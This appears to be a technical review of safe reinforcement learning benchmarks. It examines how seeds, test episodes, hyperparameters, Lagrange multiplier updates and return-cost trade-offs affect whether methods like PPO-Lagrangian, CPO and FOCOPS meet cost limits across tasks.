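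Tables typically give only an average and a standard deviation across seeds, so readers have to infer how the costs were distributed. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) trained five seeds of each method and reported a cost of 17.1 ± 34.1 for SAC-Lag on Hopper's speed-limit task. The average is under the limit of 25, but costs can't be negative, so a standard deviation twice the average means that most episodes had almost no cost and a few had a lot.

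On Hopper, if four of the five trained policies had a cost of 0 and the fifth had a cost of about 85 in every episode, the average would be 17.1 and the standard deviation 34.2. The same pattern fits SAC-Lag on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, where the table gives 195.3 ± 389.3. There the fifth policy would have broken the speed limit on about 976 of its 1,000 steps. One bad episode in five from every policy would produce the same figures, but a running robot on flat ground does much the same thing each time, so one bad policy is the likelier explanation. A method counted as compliant on Hopper may therefore well have produced one policy in five with a cost more than three times the limit.

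The average is also more reliable with more seeds. In the CRAX seed experiment, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Adding seeds beyond five narrowed the interval only slightly, and Tomilin and colleagues used ten for their main results.

At those percentages, the top of the interval would stay under a limit of 25 only if the measured average cost were at most about 13 with two seeds, 18 with three and 20 with five. A cost of 24 from three seeds, which would pass in a standard table, is compatible with a true average of 33. These figures are only a rough guide, because Tomilin and colleagues averaged the intervals across reward and cost and across all eight methods.

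The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% of the mean on the Point robot's Goal and Circle tasks, but about 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. With two seeds, it reached 382% on Lift. Some of this width comes from runs in which the robot never learns the task. A researcher with only three seeds can't tell whether they agreed by chance, as they did on two of the tasks.

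Ray and colleagues used three seeds, as did the EMCC paper. *SB-TRPO*, *SGPC* and *CORMA* used five.

### Training episodes or fresh ones

Researchers can measure the final cost in new episodes after training or take it from the end of the training log, which requires no extra episodes. *SB-TRPO* uses the log, averaging over the last 50 training episodes.

Averaging over the last training episodes has two drawbacks. First, the policy adds random variation to its actions during training to discover better ones. An engineer might turn this off on the finished robot, which could raise or lower the cost. Second, the policy keeps changing. SB-TRPO updates its policy after every 20,000 steps, so on a task with 1,000-step episodes, the last 50 episodes come from the last three versions of the policy. This is a mild case, but a method with larger swings in cost, or an average over more episodes,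 would mix policies that behave quite differently.

Fifty episodes also give only a rough estimate of a probability. If a policy is safe in 68% of episodes, as SB-TRPO's was on PointGoal2, chance alone gives the share measured over 50 episodes a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. The paper reports a spread of 7 points between seeds, so all five policies may have been about equally safe.

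Training figures and fresh episodes can give different results on whether a method complies. In the EMCC paper, CPO's cost rate on PointGoal1 was 0.01, so its average cost per training episode was about 10. After training, its average cost over fresh episodes was 42.6. The worst half of these episodes averaged 85.2, exactly twice 42.6, so the other half must have had no cost. With only ten test episodes per seed, a few bad ones could account for the whole difference, as with policy B.

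Ni and colleagues test on 20 episodes, Liu and colleagues on 100 for each trained policy, and Tomilin and colleagues on 128. The larger tests take little computation compared with training, since 100 episodes of 1,000 steps total 100,000 steps, a tenth of the shortest training runs in *SGPC*.

### One limit, and an unknown number of attempts

Meeting the usual cost limit of 25 doesn't show that a method responds to the limit. Liu and colleagues trained several methods at limits of 25, 15 and 5. On the speed-limit task for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, TD3-PID (an off-policy method with a PID-controlled multiplier) had average costs of 15.0, 19.2 and 14.2, respectively. It met the limit of 25 but exceeded both tighter limits, and its cost hardly depended on the limit.

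A method can meet one cost limit but fail at both looser and tighter ones. On Hopper, TD3-Lag, the ordinary Lagrangian version, failed at a limit of 25 with a cost of 72.9, passed at 15 with a cost of 7.3, and failed at 5 with a cost of 390.2. With five seeds per limit, one or two bad runs at some limits probably explain the difference. Testing a single limit would have shown only one of these results, and readers could not have inferred the other two from it.

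The limit may differ from task to task, but the paper has to say what each limit was and why.

It is harder to see how many configurations were tried before a result was reported. Suppose an engineer tries 25 configurations that all have a true average cost of 27, and the measured averages vary around it with a standard deviation of about 3. About six of them will appear to meet a limit of 25. If the engineer picks one of these six, the reported result will be wrong even if it is reported honestly. Running that configuration again with new seeds would usually expose the mistake, since the configuration has only a one in four chance of passing again.

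Uneven tuning also distorts comparisons between methods. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand until it performed reasonably, and they warn that the results don't show any algorithm's best possible performance. They don't say how many trial runs this took. *SB-TRPO* lightly tuned the new algorithm's one new setting but ran the rival methods on the SafePO library's default values, changing only the limit to 0. Defaults that suit a limit of 25 might not suit a limit of 0, which could explain part of the gap between the methods.

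PPO's clip value caps how far each update can move the policy and has nothing to do with safety. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on CRAX's Push task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS. A ranking of safe methods on that task would therefore have depended on who tuned them.

Small departures from a single configuration are also easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues' method tries 16 slightly altered actions at each policy update on the running tasks and 64 on the navigation tasks. They state this, and they chose the other settings they tested without tuning them to each task, but they still used two configurations, which the main results table does not show.

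### What a report has to state

To support a claim that a method meets its cost limits on many tasks with a single configuration, a report needs to give:

- every hyperparameter value, with a note of any that differ between tasks, robots or groups of tasks;
- how the researchers chose these values, including the number of trial runs, the tasks they used for tuning, and whether the rival methods got the same effort;
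- the limit for each task, the rule that generates the cost, the version of the task and the length of an episode;
- the average episodic cost and the return on each task separately;
- the number of seeds, and how many of the trained policies broke the limit;
- the number of fresh test episodes, run with seeds that played no part in the tuning;
- the share of episodes with no cost, and the average cost of the worst few per cent;
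- results for at least one tighter limit with the same hyperparameters;
- the cost rate over training, if the robot is meant to learn on real hardware.

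## Do established methods comply on every task with one set of settings?

In the three largest benchmark studies, no established method learned to keep its average cost under the limit on every task. PPO-Lagrangian came closest in CRAX, where it exceeded the limit on one of 24 task versions, with a cost of 25.3. But it was so cautious that it earned much less reward than its rivals on many of them. Three years earlier, it had exceeded the limit on more than a quarter of the tasks in Safety-Gymnasium's main results table.

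### Safety Gym: hand-tuned once per type of algorithm

Ray and colleagues used one hand-tuned set of hyperparameters per class of algorithm on all 18 constrained tasks, with three seeds per task, except that Doggo had larger batches and 100 million training steps instead of 10 million.

The results below are divided by PPO's score on each task, then averaged over the 18 tasks. TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, explicitly limits the size of each update.

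| Algorithm | Return | Violation of the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods lost two thirds or more of the return and nearly met the cost limit. CPO kept most of the return but largely failed to enforce the limit. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, which found that it enforced constraints better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues, who included Joshua Achiam, an author of the 2017 paper, attributed the difference to approximation errors on harder tasks. They also left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that the 2017 version used as a safety margin.

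These averages don't show how many tasks each method passed, but they do limit how large the violation on any one task could be. PPO-Lagrangian's violation averaged 0.004 on the six Car tasks, so its overshoot on any one of them was at most 2.4% of PPO's. Its average on the six Point tasks was 0.054, so one task could have had about a third of PPO's overshoot. CPO's violation averaged 1.065 on the Doggo tasks, so it exceeded the limit by more than PPO did.

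On harder tasks, the Lagrangian methods lost more return than compliance. From level 1 to level 2, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 35% to 13% of PPO's, while its violation fell from 0.034 to 0.019.

### Safety-Gymnasium: one list of values, 26 tasks

Ji and colleagues published a single list of hyperparameters for each algorithm in SafePO. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, for instance, start the multiplier at 0.001 and adjust it with a step size of 0.035 on every task. Only the network size varies, with layers of 64 units for most robots and 256 for Ant and Doggo on the navigation tasks. The researchers warn in the appendix that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to their settings, but they don't say how many values they tried.

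Their main table covers 26 tasks, with one policy per robot. Twenty are navigation tasks at level 1 and six are speed-limit tasks. RCPO is another Lagrangian method, and CUP, like PCPO, takes a step towards higher reward and then corrects it towards the limit. The counts below cover entries with a normalised cost of at most 1.

| Algorithm | Navigation (of 20) | Speed limit (of 6) | Total (of 26) |
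|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| CUP | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| PCPO | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| RCPO | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 5 | 12 |

All eight methods met the cost limit on AntPush1, where even PPO hardly moved the box, but none met it on RacecarButton1, where the lowest cost was 19% over the limit.

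The paper's text states that all the safe algorithms stayed within the limit on the speed-limit tasks, but its table shows four exceptions among 48 results. PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS slightly exceeded the limit on the swimming robot, with costs of 27.7 and 32.6. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it slightly on HalfCheetah, at 25.2, and by a wide margin on Humanoid, at 59.9. The multi-agent form of CPO exceeded the limit on four of eight speed-limit tasks. The multi-agent form of PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it only on the swimmer, with a cost of 59.7, and the table in the main text omits that task.

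PPO-Lagrangian's 14 passes on the navigation tasks also look better than they are, because a robot can meet the cost limit by barely moving. On seven of those tasks its return was under 15% of PPO's, and on RacecarPush1 it was negative.

At level 2, which appears only in the appendix, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit on 11 of 20 navigation tasks. It met the limit on all eight tasks with the legged robots, Ant and Doggo, but mostly earned very little return (1.01 on AntGoal2, against 86.14 for PPO). With the other three robots, it met the limit on three of 12 tasks.

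### The same algorithm in different libraries

The number of tasks on which a method meets the cost limit depends partly on its implementation. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on the same ten tasks with a cost limit of 25. CPO met the limit on six tasks in SafePO, five in RL-Safety-Algorithms, and three in OpenAI's original code.

OmniSafe is a larger library from an overlapping team. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* reports costs on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, six with speed limits and eight with navigation, after ten million training steps with default hyperparameters. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was within the limit on eight tasks. SafePO's version also passed eight of the 14, but not the same eight. On CarButton1, SafePO's version passed with a cost of 11.9 and OmniSafe's failed with 55.5. On PointButton1, SafePO's failed with 33.0 and OmniSafe's passed with 20.8.

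This is unsurprising given how widely the results vary. OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 55.5 ± 89.6 on CarButton1 and 25.8 ± 35.0 on PointGoal1. When the standard deviation is larger than the average, whether the average is over or under 25 is close to luck, so the 19 out of 26 above could easily have been 17 or 21 with other seeds.

The OmniSafe figures also help explain TRPO-Lagrangian's bad result on Humanoid. OmniSafe reports a cost of 59.6 ± 117.4 there, and the average is nearly the same as SafePO's, so the two tables may well share training runs. OmniSafe's published script uses five seeds, so a standard deviation of twice the average again suggests that one policy in five was bad, with a cost of about 294. On Swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 28.0 ± 4.1, a small miss that looks much more consistent.

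CPO passed all six speed-limit tasks in OmniSafe and none of the eight navigation tasks. P3O passed four speed-limit tasks and no navigation tasks, and its returns were near zero on all eight navigation tasks.

### Passing by ending the episode

Two methods in the OmniSafe table meet the limit on all 14 tasks. They are versions of PPO and TRPO that end the episode once the robot has used up its cost budget. On five of the eight navigation tasks, the PPO version's cost was 25.00 ± 0.00, as happens when every test episode uses up the budget and then stops. The TRPO version also has five such entries.

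By the definition of compliance used here, this is a perfect score with the library's default settings, but it doesn't show that the robot learned to be safe on 14 tasks. On PointButton2, the PPO version used its whole cost budget in every episode, and its cost would presumably have kept rising without the cut-off. The cut-off still has some value. The two versions earned more return than PPO-Lagrangian on all eight navigation tasks, and a real robot could use the same rule if it can measure its own cost and stop safely. A warehouse cart probably can, but stopping is harder for a humanoid in mid-stride.

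### CRAX: 24 task versions and ten seeds

The CRAX study is the best test so far of one configuration across tasks. Tomilin and colleagues took the network design and basic PPO settings from Brax, a GPU simulator whose defaults suit walking and running without constraints. They used one shared configuration for all eight tasks at all three levels, plus a few fixed values specific to each algorithm. Each run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as many as in OmniSafe's tests, and each result averages ten seeds.

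The cost limit was 25 per episode throughout, although episodes last 200 steps in Reach and 2,000 in Push, Pathway and Velocity. Where an unsafe step costs 1, this allows 12.5% of steps to be unsafe in the shorter episodes and 1.25% in the longer ones. The algorithms that use a multiplier or a penalty compare cost with the limit per step, which is probably part of why PPO-Lagrangian's step size for the multiplier is 3 in CRAX and 0.035 in SafePO. Copying the value from one library to the other would produce a very different algorithm.

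The first column of figures in the next table counts the task versions on which a method's average cost was below 25. The second applies a looser limit of 27.5, which is 10% higher, to the same results. The last counts the versions on which the method earned the most reward among methods with an average cost below 25.

| Method | Below 25 (of 24) | Up to 27.5 (of 24) | Highest safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|
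| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 19 | 24 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 22 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 21 | 3 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Sauté | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| PPO | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The strict count exaggerates the differences between some methods. The PID version failed five times, four of them at level 2, but its highest cost was 26.5, so it passes every task with 10% of slack. Whether that slack is acceptable depends on the robot, and an engineer who needs costs to stay within 25 could probably set the limit at 23. A similar adjustment would not fix Sauté or PPO with a fixed penalty, whose costs reached 294 and 418 on the hardest Push task.

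The methods that comply easily also tend to leave much of the cost budget unused. On the middle level of Goal, PPO-Lagrangian scored 16.7 with a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS scored 73.3 with a cost of 24.6.

FOCOPS has the opposite problem on tasks with legged robots, where it meets the cost limit but earns little reward. Nine of its 20 passes came from Velocity, Pathway and Lift, where it met the limit at every level, but its reward on those nine was never above 11% of PPO's. On the easiest speed-limit task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. With the same settings that made it the strongest method on Push, FOCOPS trained a simulated humanoid that could hardly run.

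Even a method counted as winning a task can earn almost no reward. At the hardest level of Lift, where the six-legged robot may use only two feet, PPO earned 15.6 by breaking the rule. The five methods that met the limit earned between 0 and 0.1. P3O earned the 0.1, which counts as one of its eight wins.

P3O's record also doesn't reflect its violations during training. Of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked at level 1, it learned fastest on average, but it had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any method exceeded the limit, except Circle. On the humanoid's speed-limit task, its average overshoot across the run was larger than the budget itself. These violations don't matter in a simulator, but they would make P3O an odd choice on a real machine, despite its eight wins.

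They also ran SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy method, on four level 1 tasks, again with a single configuration. It met the cost limit on all four, but its cost was 5.4 on Goal and 0.4 on Ant's speed-limit task, and it earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on both.

### What happens when the settings change

Tomilin and colleagues then changed the hyperparameters one at a time, with three seeds each, on the easiest versions of Goal, Push and Reach. They varied the learning rate, the bonus for random exploration (the entropy coefficient), the discount, a smoothing setting for the advantages and PPO's clip value, which FOCOPS doesn't use. The table shows each method's lowest and highest results across all these changes.

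| Method | Cost, Goal | Cost, Push | Cost, Reach | Reward, Push | Reward, Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.3–25.0 | 24.6–25.1 | 22.8–32.0 | 4.7–81.2 | 11.8–117.3 |
| PID multiplier | 23.9–25.1 | 21.1–25.2 | 21.8–31.4 | 4.0–81.4 | 11.0–110.5 |
| P3O | 24.0–25.5 | 24.6–25.9 | 22.1–49.8 | 9.8–82.1 | 21.4–116.4 |
| FOCOPS | 24.8–25.2 | 24.2–26.4 | 22.1–24.4 | 29.3–53.5 | 22.8–116.8 |

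On Push, PPO-Lagrangian's cost varied by half a unit across settings, while its reward varied by a factor of 17. The multiplier controlled cost under almost any settings, but how well the robot did the task depended on them. Compliance was less consistent on Reach, where P3O exceeded the cost limit with six of its 11 configurations, including the base one, and PPO-Lagrangian's cost reached 32.0 without the exploration bonus.

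The safety mechanism's own settings mattered less than one might expect. Raising the multiplier's step size tenfold left PPO-Lagrangian's cost between 24.5 and 25.2 on Goal and Push, but its cost was 28.3 on Reach. Lowering the PID version's proportional gain from 10 to 1 raised its cost on Goal to 28.3.

Sauté is the clear exception. With its discount on the cost budget set to 0.95, the robot exceeded the limit on all three tasks, with costs from 84 to 102. At 0.999, costs fell to between 0.2 and 11.4, but returns were negative on Goal and Push. This sensitivity could help explain why Sauté's results differ so much between the two libraries. In OmniSafe, its PPO version passed 12 of 14 tasks but had negative returns on all four button tasks, while in CRAX, Sauté passed 6 of 24. The discount may be only part of the reason, since the tasks and the length of training also differ.

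Some changes helped on every task, which is the most encouraging result for using a single configuration. PPO's clip value had a large effect on Push, and for PPO-Lagrangian the lower value, 0.1, also raised the reward on Goal from 33.9 to 37.2 and on Reach from 38.0 to 108.7. The cost stayed below 25 on all three tasks. In this case at least, one round of tuning would have found a better setting for all of them.

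But the better setting doesn't carry over between algorithms. Raising the exploration bonus from 0.005 to 0.02 increased PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Push from 25.3 to 70.1 but cut FOCOPS's from 50.3 to 29.3.

The sweep's three seeds are few for Push and Reach. On Reach, PPO-Lagrangian with its base settings scored 56.8 in the sweep and 100.2 in the main comparison, which also ran for 500 million steps but used ten seeds. A twofold difference between two settings on that task may therefore mean nothing, although the clip value's effect on Push is convincing because three methods show it. A larger limitation is that the sweep includes no robot that walks or runs. Goal and Push use the simple Point robot, and Reach uses a two-link arm. The sweep can't show whether another setting would have let FOCOPS learn to run, or whether PPO-Lagrangian's cost would have been as steady on a humanoid.

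### Away from the home benchmark

All of these results come from tasks similar to those on which researchers developed the methods. The Brax defaults are a mild case of settings being used outside the tasks they were chosen for. With these defaults, three methods earned less than half of the reward they could have had on Push, although average costs stayed between 24.6 and 25.3.

Established methods did worse at driving. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained four of them in SafeMetaDrive, a simulator where the policy drives a car through traffic. Each collision has a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 1 instead of the usual 25. At the end of training, the success rates averaged over five seeds were 8.8% for CPO, 7.6% for TRPO with a PID multiplier, 8% for Sauté and 22% for CRPO. Sauté's total cost over training was 10,170, more than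 three times any other method's.

The task was possible. When Mani and colleagues gave the policies an extra input, a learned estimate of how many steps away the next unsafe state is, CPO's success rate rose to 47% and CRPO's to 53%. However, they tested this input and not the older methods' hyperparameters, so their experiment doesn't show whether poor settings or the much tighter limit caused those methods' poor results. They also report total cost over training, which doesn't show whether the final policies averaged at most one collision per drive.

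The same paper also includes a small test on PointGoal1, a standard task, with the limit tightened to 10. All four methods exceeded that limit on average over the whole of training, with between 10.8 and 16.1 units of cost per 1,000 steps. Their returns were low, between 3.0 and 7.5.

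## Why do the same settings meet the limit on one task and miss it on another?

A method can miss its cost limit because its settings are poorly suited to the task, or because the task offers almost no reward at that level of cost. Telling these apart requires knowing how much return is possible at each cost, which ordinary benchmark tables don't show. Spoor and colleagues measured the possible return at each cost on the eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in their study.

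The researchers trained 2,480 policies for 35 million steps each, which took about 57,000 processor-core hours in total. In 2,000 of these runs, the Lagrange multiplier λ stayed fixed at one of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. The other 480 runs compared three ways of setting λ, at cost limits of 10 and 25 for Point and 25 and 400 for the running robots. Apart from λ and the rule for updating it, every run used the same hyperparameters.

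### The return-cost frontier

On a chart of all the policies trained on one task, with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, the return-cost frontier is the upper edge of the points. It shows the highest return reached at each cost. A cost limit is a vertical line on this chart, and an ideal algorithm would produce a policy where that line crosses the frontier.

The slope at that point is the extra return gained by allowing one more unit of cost. Where the curve is steep, lowering the limit slightly loses a lot of return, so the limit is tight. Where it is flat, lowering the limit slightly loses almost none. A limit of 25 can therefore be tight on one task and loose on another.

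Spoor and colleagues describe a differently shaped curve for each of three tasks. On Point's circling task, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then levels off. On the button task, it climbs fairly evenly. On Hopper's speed-limit task, it is steep below about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that.

The next table compares returns at the two limits for the ordinary gradient update of λ:

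| Task | Limits | Return at the tighter limit | Return at the looser limit | Effect of tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 and 25 | 42.4 | 41.8 | +2% |
| PointGoal1 | 10 and 25 | 6.6 | 22.8 | −71% |
| PointButton1 | 10 and 25 | 0.47 | 5.59 | −92% |
| PointPush1 | 10 and 25 | 0.59 | 4.38 | −87% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 25 and 400 | 1,683 | 1,683 | 0% |
| Walker2d, speed limit | 25 and 400 | 3,128 | 3,400 | −8% |
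| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 25 and 400 | 2,746 | 2,940 | −7% |
| Ant, speed limit | 25 and 400 | 3,387 | 2,727 | +24% |

A looser limit can't lower the best possible return, so Ant's result must come from training that fell short of the frontier. Spoor and colleagues call the speed-limit tasks more restrictive because their frontiers are generally steeper, but they attribute the difference to the scales of return and cost. Tightening the limit reduced return by a far larger percentage on three of the four Point tasks than on the speed-limit tasks.

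The frontier also explains why the right multiplier differs between tasks. For a given λ, training looks for the policy that maximises return minus λ times cost. If $R(C)$ is the frontier's return at cost $C$, the maximum of $R(C) - \lambda C$ lies where

$$\frac{dR}{dC} = \lambda,$$

so the multiplier that keeps cost at the limit equals the frontier's slope there. Two tasks rarely have the same slope at a cost of 25.

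Where the frontier is straight, every point on it is optimal for the same λ, and a tiny change in λ can move the policy from one end to the other. Where the curve steepens again, as Hopper's does, the best policy for a fixed λ is at one of the ends, as in the cosine example of Ramirez and colleagues. Something similar probably happened on HalfCheetah. With a limit of 400 and the best fixed λ, the average cost was 283.8, with a standard deviation of 427.6 across seeds. Three policies with a cost of about 930 and seven with a cost of about 5 would give almost exactly those figures. The result counts as compliance because the average is below the limit, and it had the highest return of the three methods at that limit, but possibly none of the policies had a cost near 400.

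These frontiers show the trade-offs PPO reached, and better ones may be possible. When Spoor and colleagues repeated the circling task with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, they got a less favourable curve, though they used only five seeds.

### Twelve of sixteen, or fifteen

Eight tasks with two cost limits each make 16 pairs. The table below shows how many pairs met the limit, based on the average cost over the last 5% of training.

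| How λ was set | Met the limit (of 16) | At most 10% over | Lowest and highest cost, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient update | 12 | 15 | 0.78 and 1.11 |
| PID update | 9 | 12 | 0.41 and 2.75 |
| Best fixed value for each pair | 9 | 12 | 0.02 and 1.27 |

With one configuration, the gradient update brought the average cost to between 78% and 111% of limits that ranged from 10 to 400. Its four misses were 0.35, 0.52, 1.73 and 2.75 over a limit of 25. All three methods failed to meet the limit of 25 on PointGoal1, but a pass/fail result hides how much the misses differed. The fixed multiplier exceeded the limit by 0.48, the gradient update by 0.52 and the PID update by 5.8.

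Although the fixed multiplier was tuned for each pair, it did no better than PID. One of its nine successes was Ant at a limit of 25, where the average cost was 0.52 and the average return was −2,602.

PID control was meant to improve on the gradient update, but its gains were probably too small here. Spoor and colleagues set both the proportional and integral gains to 0.0001 and the derivative gain to 0. In their formulas, the integral gain corresponds to the gradient update's step size, which was 0.035, or 350 times larger. When they tightened PointGoal1's limit from 25 to 10, the PID version's cost fell only from 30.8 to 27.5. With a cost 17.5 over the limit, an integral gain of 0.0001 raises λ by 0.00175 per update. Raising λ by 1 therefore takes about 570 updates, or 11 million steps, a third of the whole run. They acknowledge that they tested only one set of PID gains, so their results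 don't show much about how PID control would perform with larger ones.

### Costs on different scales

Unconstrained PPO had an average cost of about 48 on PointGoal1 and about 958 on Ant's speed-limit task. If a policy with those costs reaches the multiplier update with a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.035, the plain rule raises λ by

$$0.035 \times (48 - 25) \approx 0.8 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.035 \times (958 - 25) \approx 33.$$

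The same setting gives a response 40 times stronger on Ant than on PointGoal1. SafePO's code divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, so if λ starts near 0, cost gets about 97% of the weight in the next policy update on Ant and about 45% on PointGoal1.

λ also falls much more slowly than it rises. Cost can't drop below 0, so at a limit of 25 the plain rule lowers λ by at most 0.035 × 25 = 0.875 per update. After one jump to 33, λ needs at least 38 updates to get back to 0, and for most of that time the Ant learns little except to avoid cost.

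But widely used code often doesn't follow the plain rule. According to SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, SafePO updates the multiplier with Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient size. Adam's first step equals the step size whatever the gradient, so λ would rise from its starting value of 0.001 to 0.036 on both tasks, and the 40-fold difference would disappear. In OmniSafe, the user names an optimiser in the settings. Spoor and colleagues ran their experiments in OmniSafe, but they write the update in its plain form and list no optimiser for λ.

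Later in training, Adam again makes λ respond differently across tasks, but in the opposite direction, with λ rising more slowly where early violations were larger. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot's cost is 900 over the limit for 100 updates and then 5 over for another 100. With Adam's usual settings, λ is then rising by about 0.0003 per update, because the early violations still inflate Adam's running measure of violation size. If the early excess had been 20 instead of 900, λ would be rising by about 0.012 per update, more than 40 times as fast. A small violation would therefore last much longer on Ant than on PointGoal1.

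### Rescaling the gradients

Differences in the scale of rewards are a separate problem. Spoor and colleagues handled it in every run with the correction that Stooke and colleagues introduced, which multiplies the cost gradient by β, the length of the reward gradient divided by that of the cost gradient. The policy update follows the direction

$$(1-u)\,\nabla J_r - u\,\beta\,\nabla J_c, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

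with β smoothed over recent updates. At λ = 3, for example, cost has three quarters of the weight.

But the rescaling applies only to the policy's update. The multiplier's update still adds η times the excess, in raw units of episodic cost, so the plain rule moves λ by 0.8 on one task and 33 on the other. Dividing the excess by the limit wouldn't help, because the limit is 25 on both.

Spoor and colleagues found that the best fixed λ depended strongly on the task and the limit, although in theory the rescaling should make the correct multiplier the same everywhere. At the best policy for a given limit, the two gradients point the same way, with $\nabla J_r = \lambda^* \nabla J_c$, where λ* is the correct multiplier without rescaling. The ratio β then equals λ*, so the update is zero only at λ = 1, whatever the task or limit. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the algorithm estimates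 gradients from samples. Random error makes the estimates longer, by an amount that differs between tasks and between reward and cost, so β no longer equals λ*.

In SafePO's experiments, normalising the robot's observations consistently helped, but normalising rewards sometimes did not. The exceptions were clearest on the Hopper and Walker2d speed-limit tasks.

### The delay between the multiplier and the policy

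λ usually changes once per batch of data. In OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code, the algorithm first updates λ from the average cost of recent episodes, then updates the policy with the new λ. The effect of that change on cost appears only in the next batch, which is what produced the endless swings in the invented Lagrangian example.

Whether such swings die out depends partly on the task. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, studied this in a simplified model where a single number θ describes the policy. The return is $-\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, so $a$ measures how sharply return drops as the policy moves away from its best value. The cost relative to the limit is $c\,\theta + b$, so $c$ measures how strongly cost responds to the policy. With a policy learning rate α and a multiplier step size η, the updates are

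$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(a\theta + c\lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(c\theta + b),$$

and the two oscillate exactly when

$$\frac{\eta}{\alpha} > \frac{a^2}{4c^2}.$$

The left side depends on the engineer's settings and the right side on the task. If cost responds twice as strongly on a new task, swings begin at a quarter of the previous ratio.

Baelde also collected the default step sizes in three reference codebases as of August 2026. All three use 0.0003 for the policy. The multiplier's step size is 0.05 in OpenAI's original code, which is 167 times the policy's, and 0.035 in OmniSafe and SafePO, which is 117 times. At a ratio of 117, the model avoids oscillation only if $a$ is at least about 22 times $c$. These ratios overstate the real gap, because the policy takes many gradient steps for each multiplier step.

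Convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning usually assume that the Lagrange multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Practitioners prefer a fast multiplier because a slow one leaves violations uncorrected for longer.

The model is only an approximation near the best policy, and one experiment seems to contradict it. When Stooke and colleagues raised the integral gain, which corresponds to η, the oscillations shrank and then disappeared. Baelde suggests that a faster multiplier may oscillate at a frequency that policy improvement no longer excites, but hasn't tested this.

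A second mismatch between the two updates is that the policy learns from a cost critic, while the multiplier uses the raw episode cost. Baelde shows that in an environment that changes periodically, the critic can lag behind and make λ oscillate persistently. This was tested with a Lagrangian version of SAC on a one-step problem where the strength of the cost varied by ±40%. At the cycle length where the model predicted this problem, λ locked into the oscillation in all ten runs with a step-size ratio of 100 and in none with a ratio of 10. Using one cost estimate for both updates removes this effect, but any constant error in the critic then shifts the true cost away from the limit by the same amount.

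### A discounted critic and an undiscounted limit

The critic also discounts future cost, while the limit applies to undiscounted cost. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) calls the discounted framework "problematic when the cost constraint is undiscounted" and changes CPO to limit the average cost per step instead.

How much discounting distorts cost depends on when the unsafe steps happen. In an episode of 1,000 steps with 25 unsafe ones and γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is about 22 if the unsafe steps come first and about 0.001 if they come last.

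The Lagrangian methods update the multiplier λ using the undiscounted cost, which is the right target, but they still update the policy using a critic that discounts future costs. A cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value, and one 300 steps ahead for 5%. This hardly matters on a speed-limit task, because the cost comes almost as soon as the robot goes too fast. On a navigation task, choosing a route through a cluster of hazards may lead to costs much later. A higher λ can't fix that, since it raises the weight of near and distant costs alike.

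In practice the effect may be small. Spoor and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 throughout, so their runs can't isolate its effect. Tomilin and colleagues varied the discount and found that it mattered less than the learning rate. But they tested only simple robots and changed the discount within each task, so their results give limited evidence about differences between tasks.

### Random layouts

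The navigation tasks rearrange their obstacles every episode, so the same policy can have no cost in one episode and a very high cost in the next. One unsafe event can also lead to others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* gives the example of a robot that hits an obstacle and is then more likely to stay in a dangerous position, which produces a few episodes with very high costs.

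This makes the cost measurements used to update the multiplier λ noisy. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten, for an average of 10. The standard deviation of a single episode's cost is then 30. Spoor and colleagues collected 20 episodes of 1,000 steps per update, and the average cost of 20 episodes from the example policy would have a standard deviation of 6.7. With the plain update and a step size of 0.035, this noise would typically move λ by about 0.23 each time. The batch would contain no costly episode 12% of the time, and λ would then fall although the policy was no safer.

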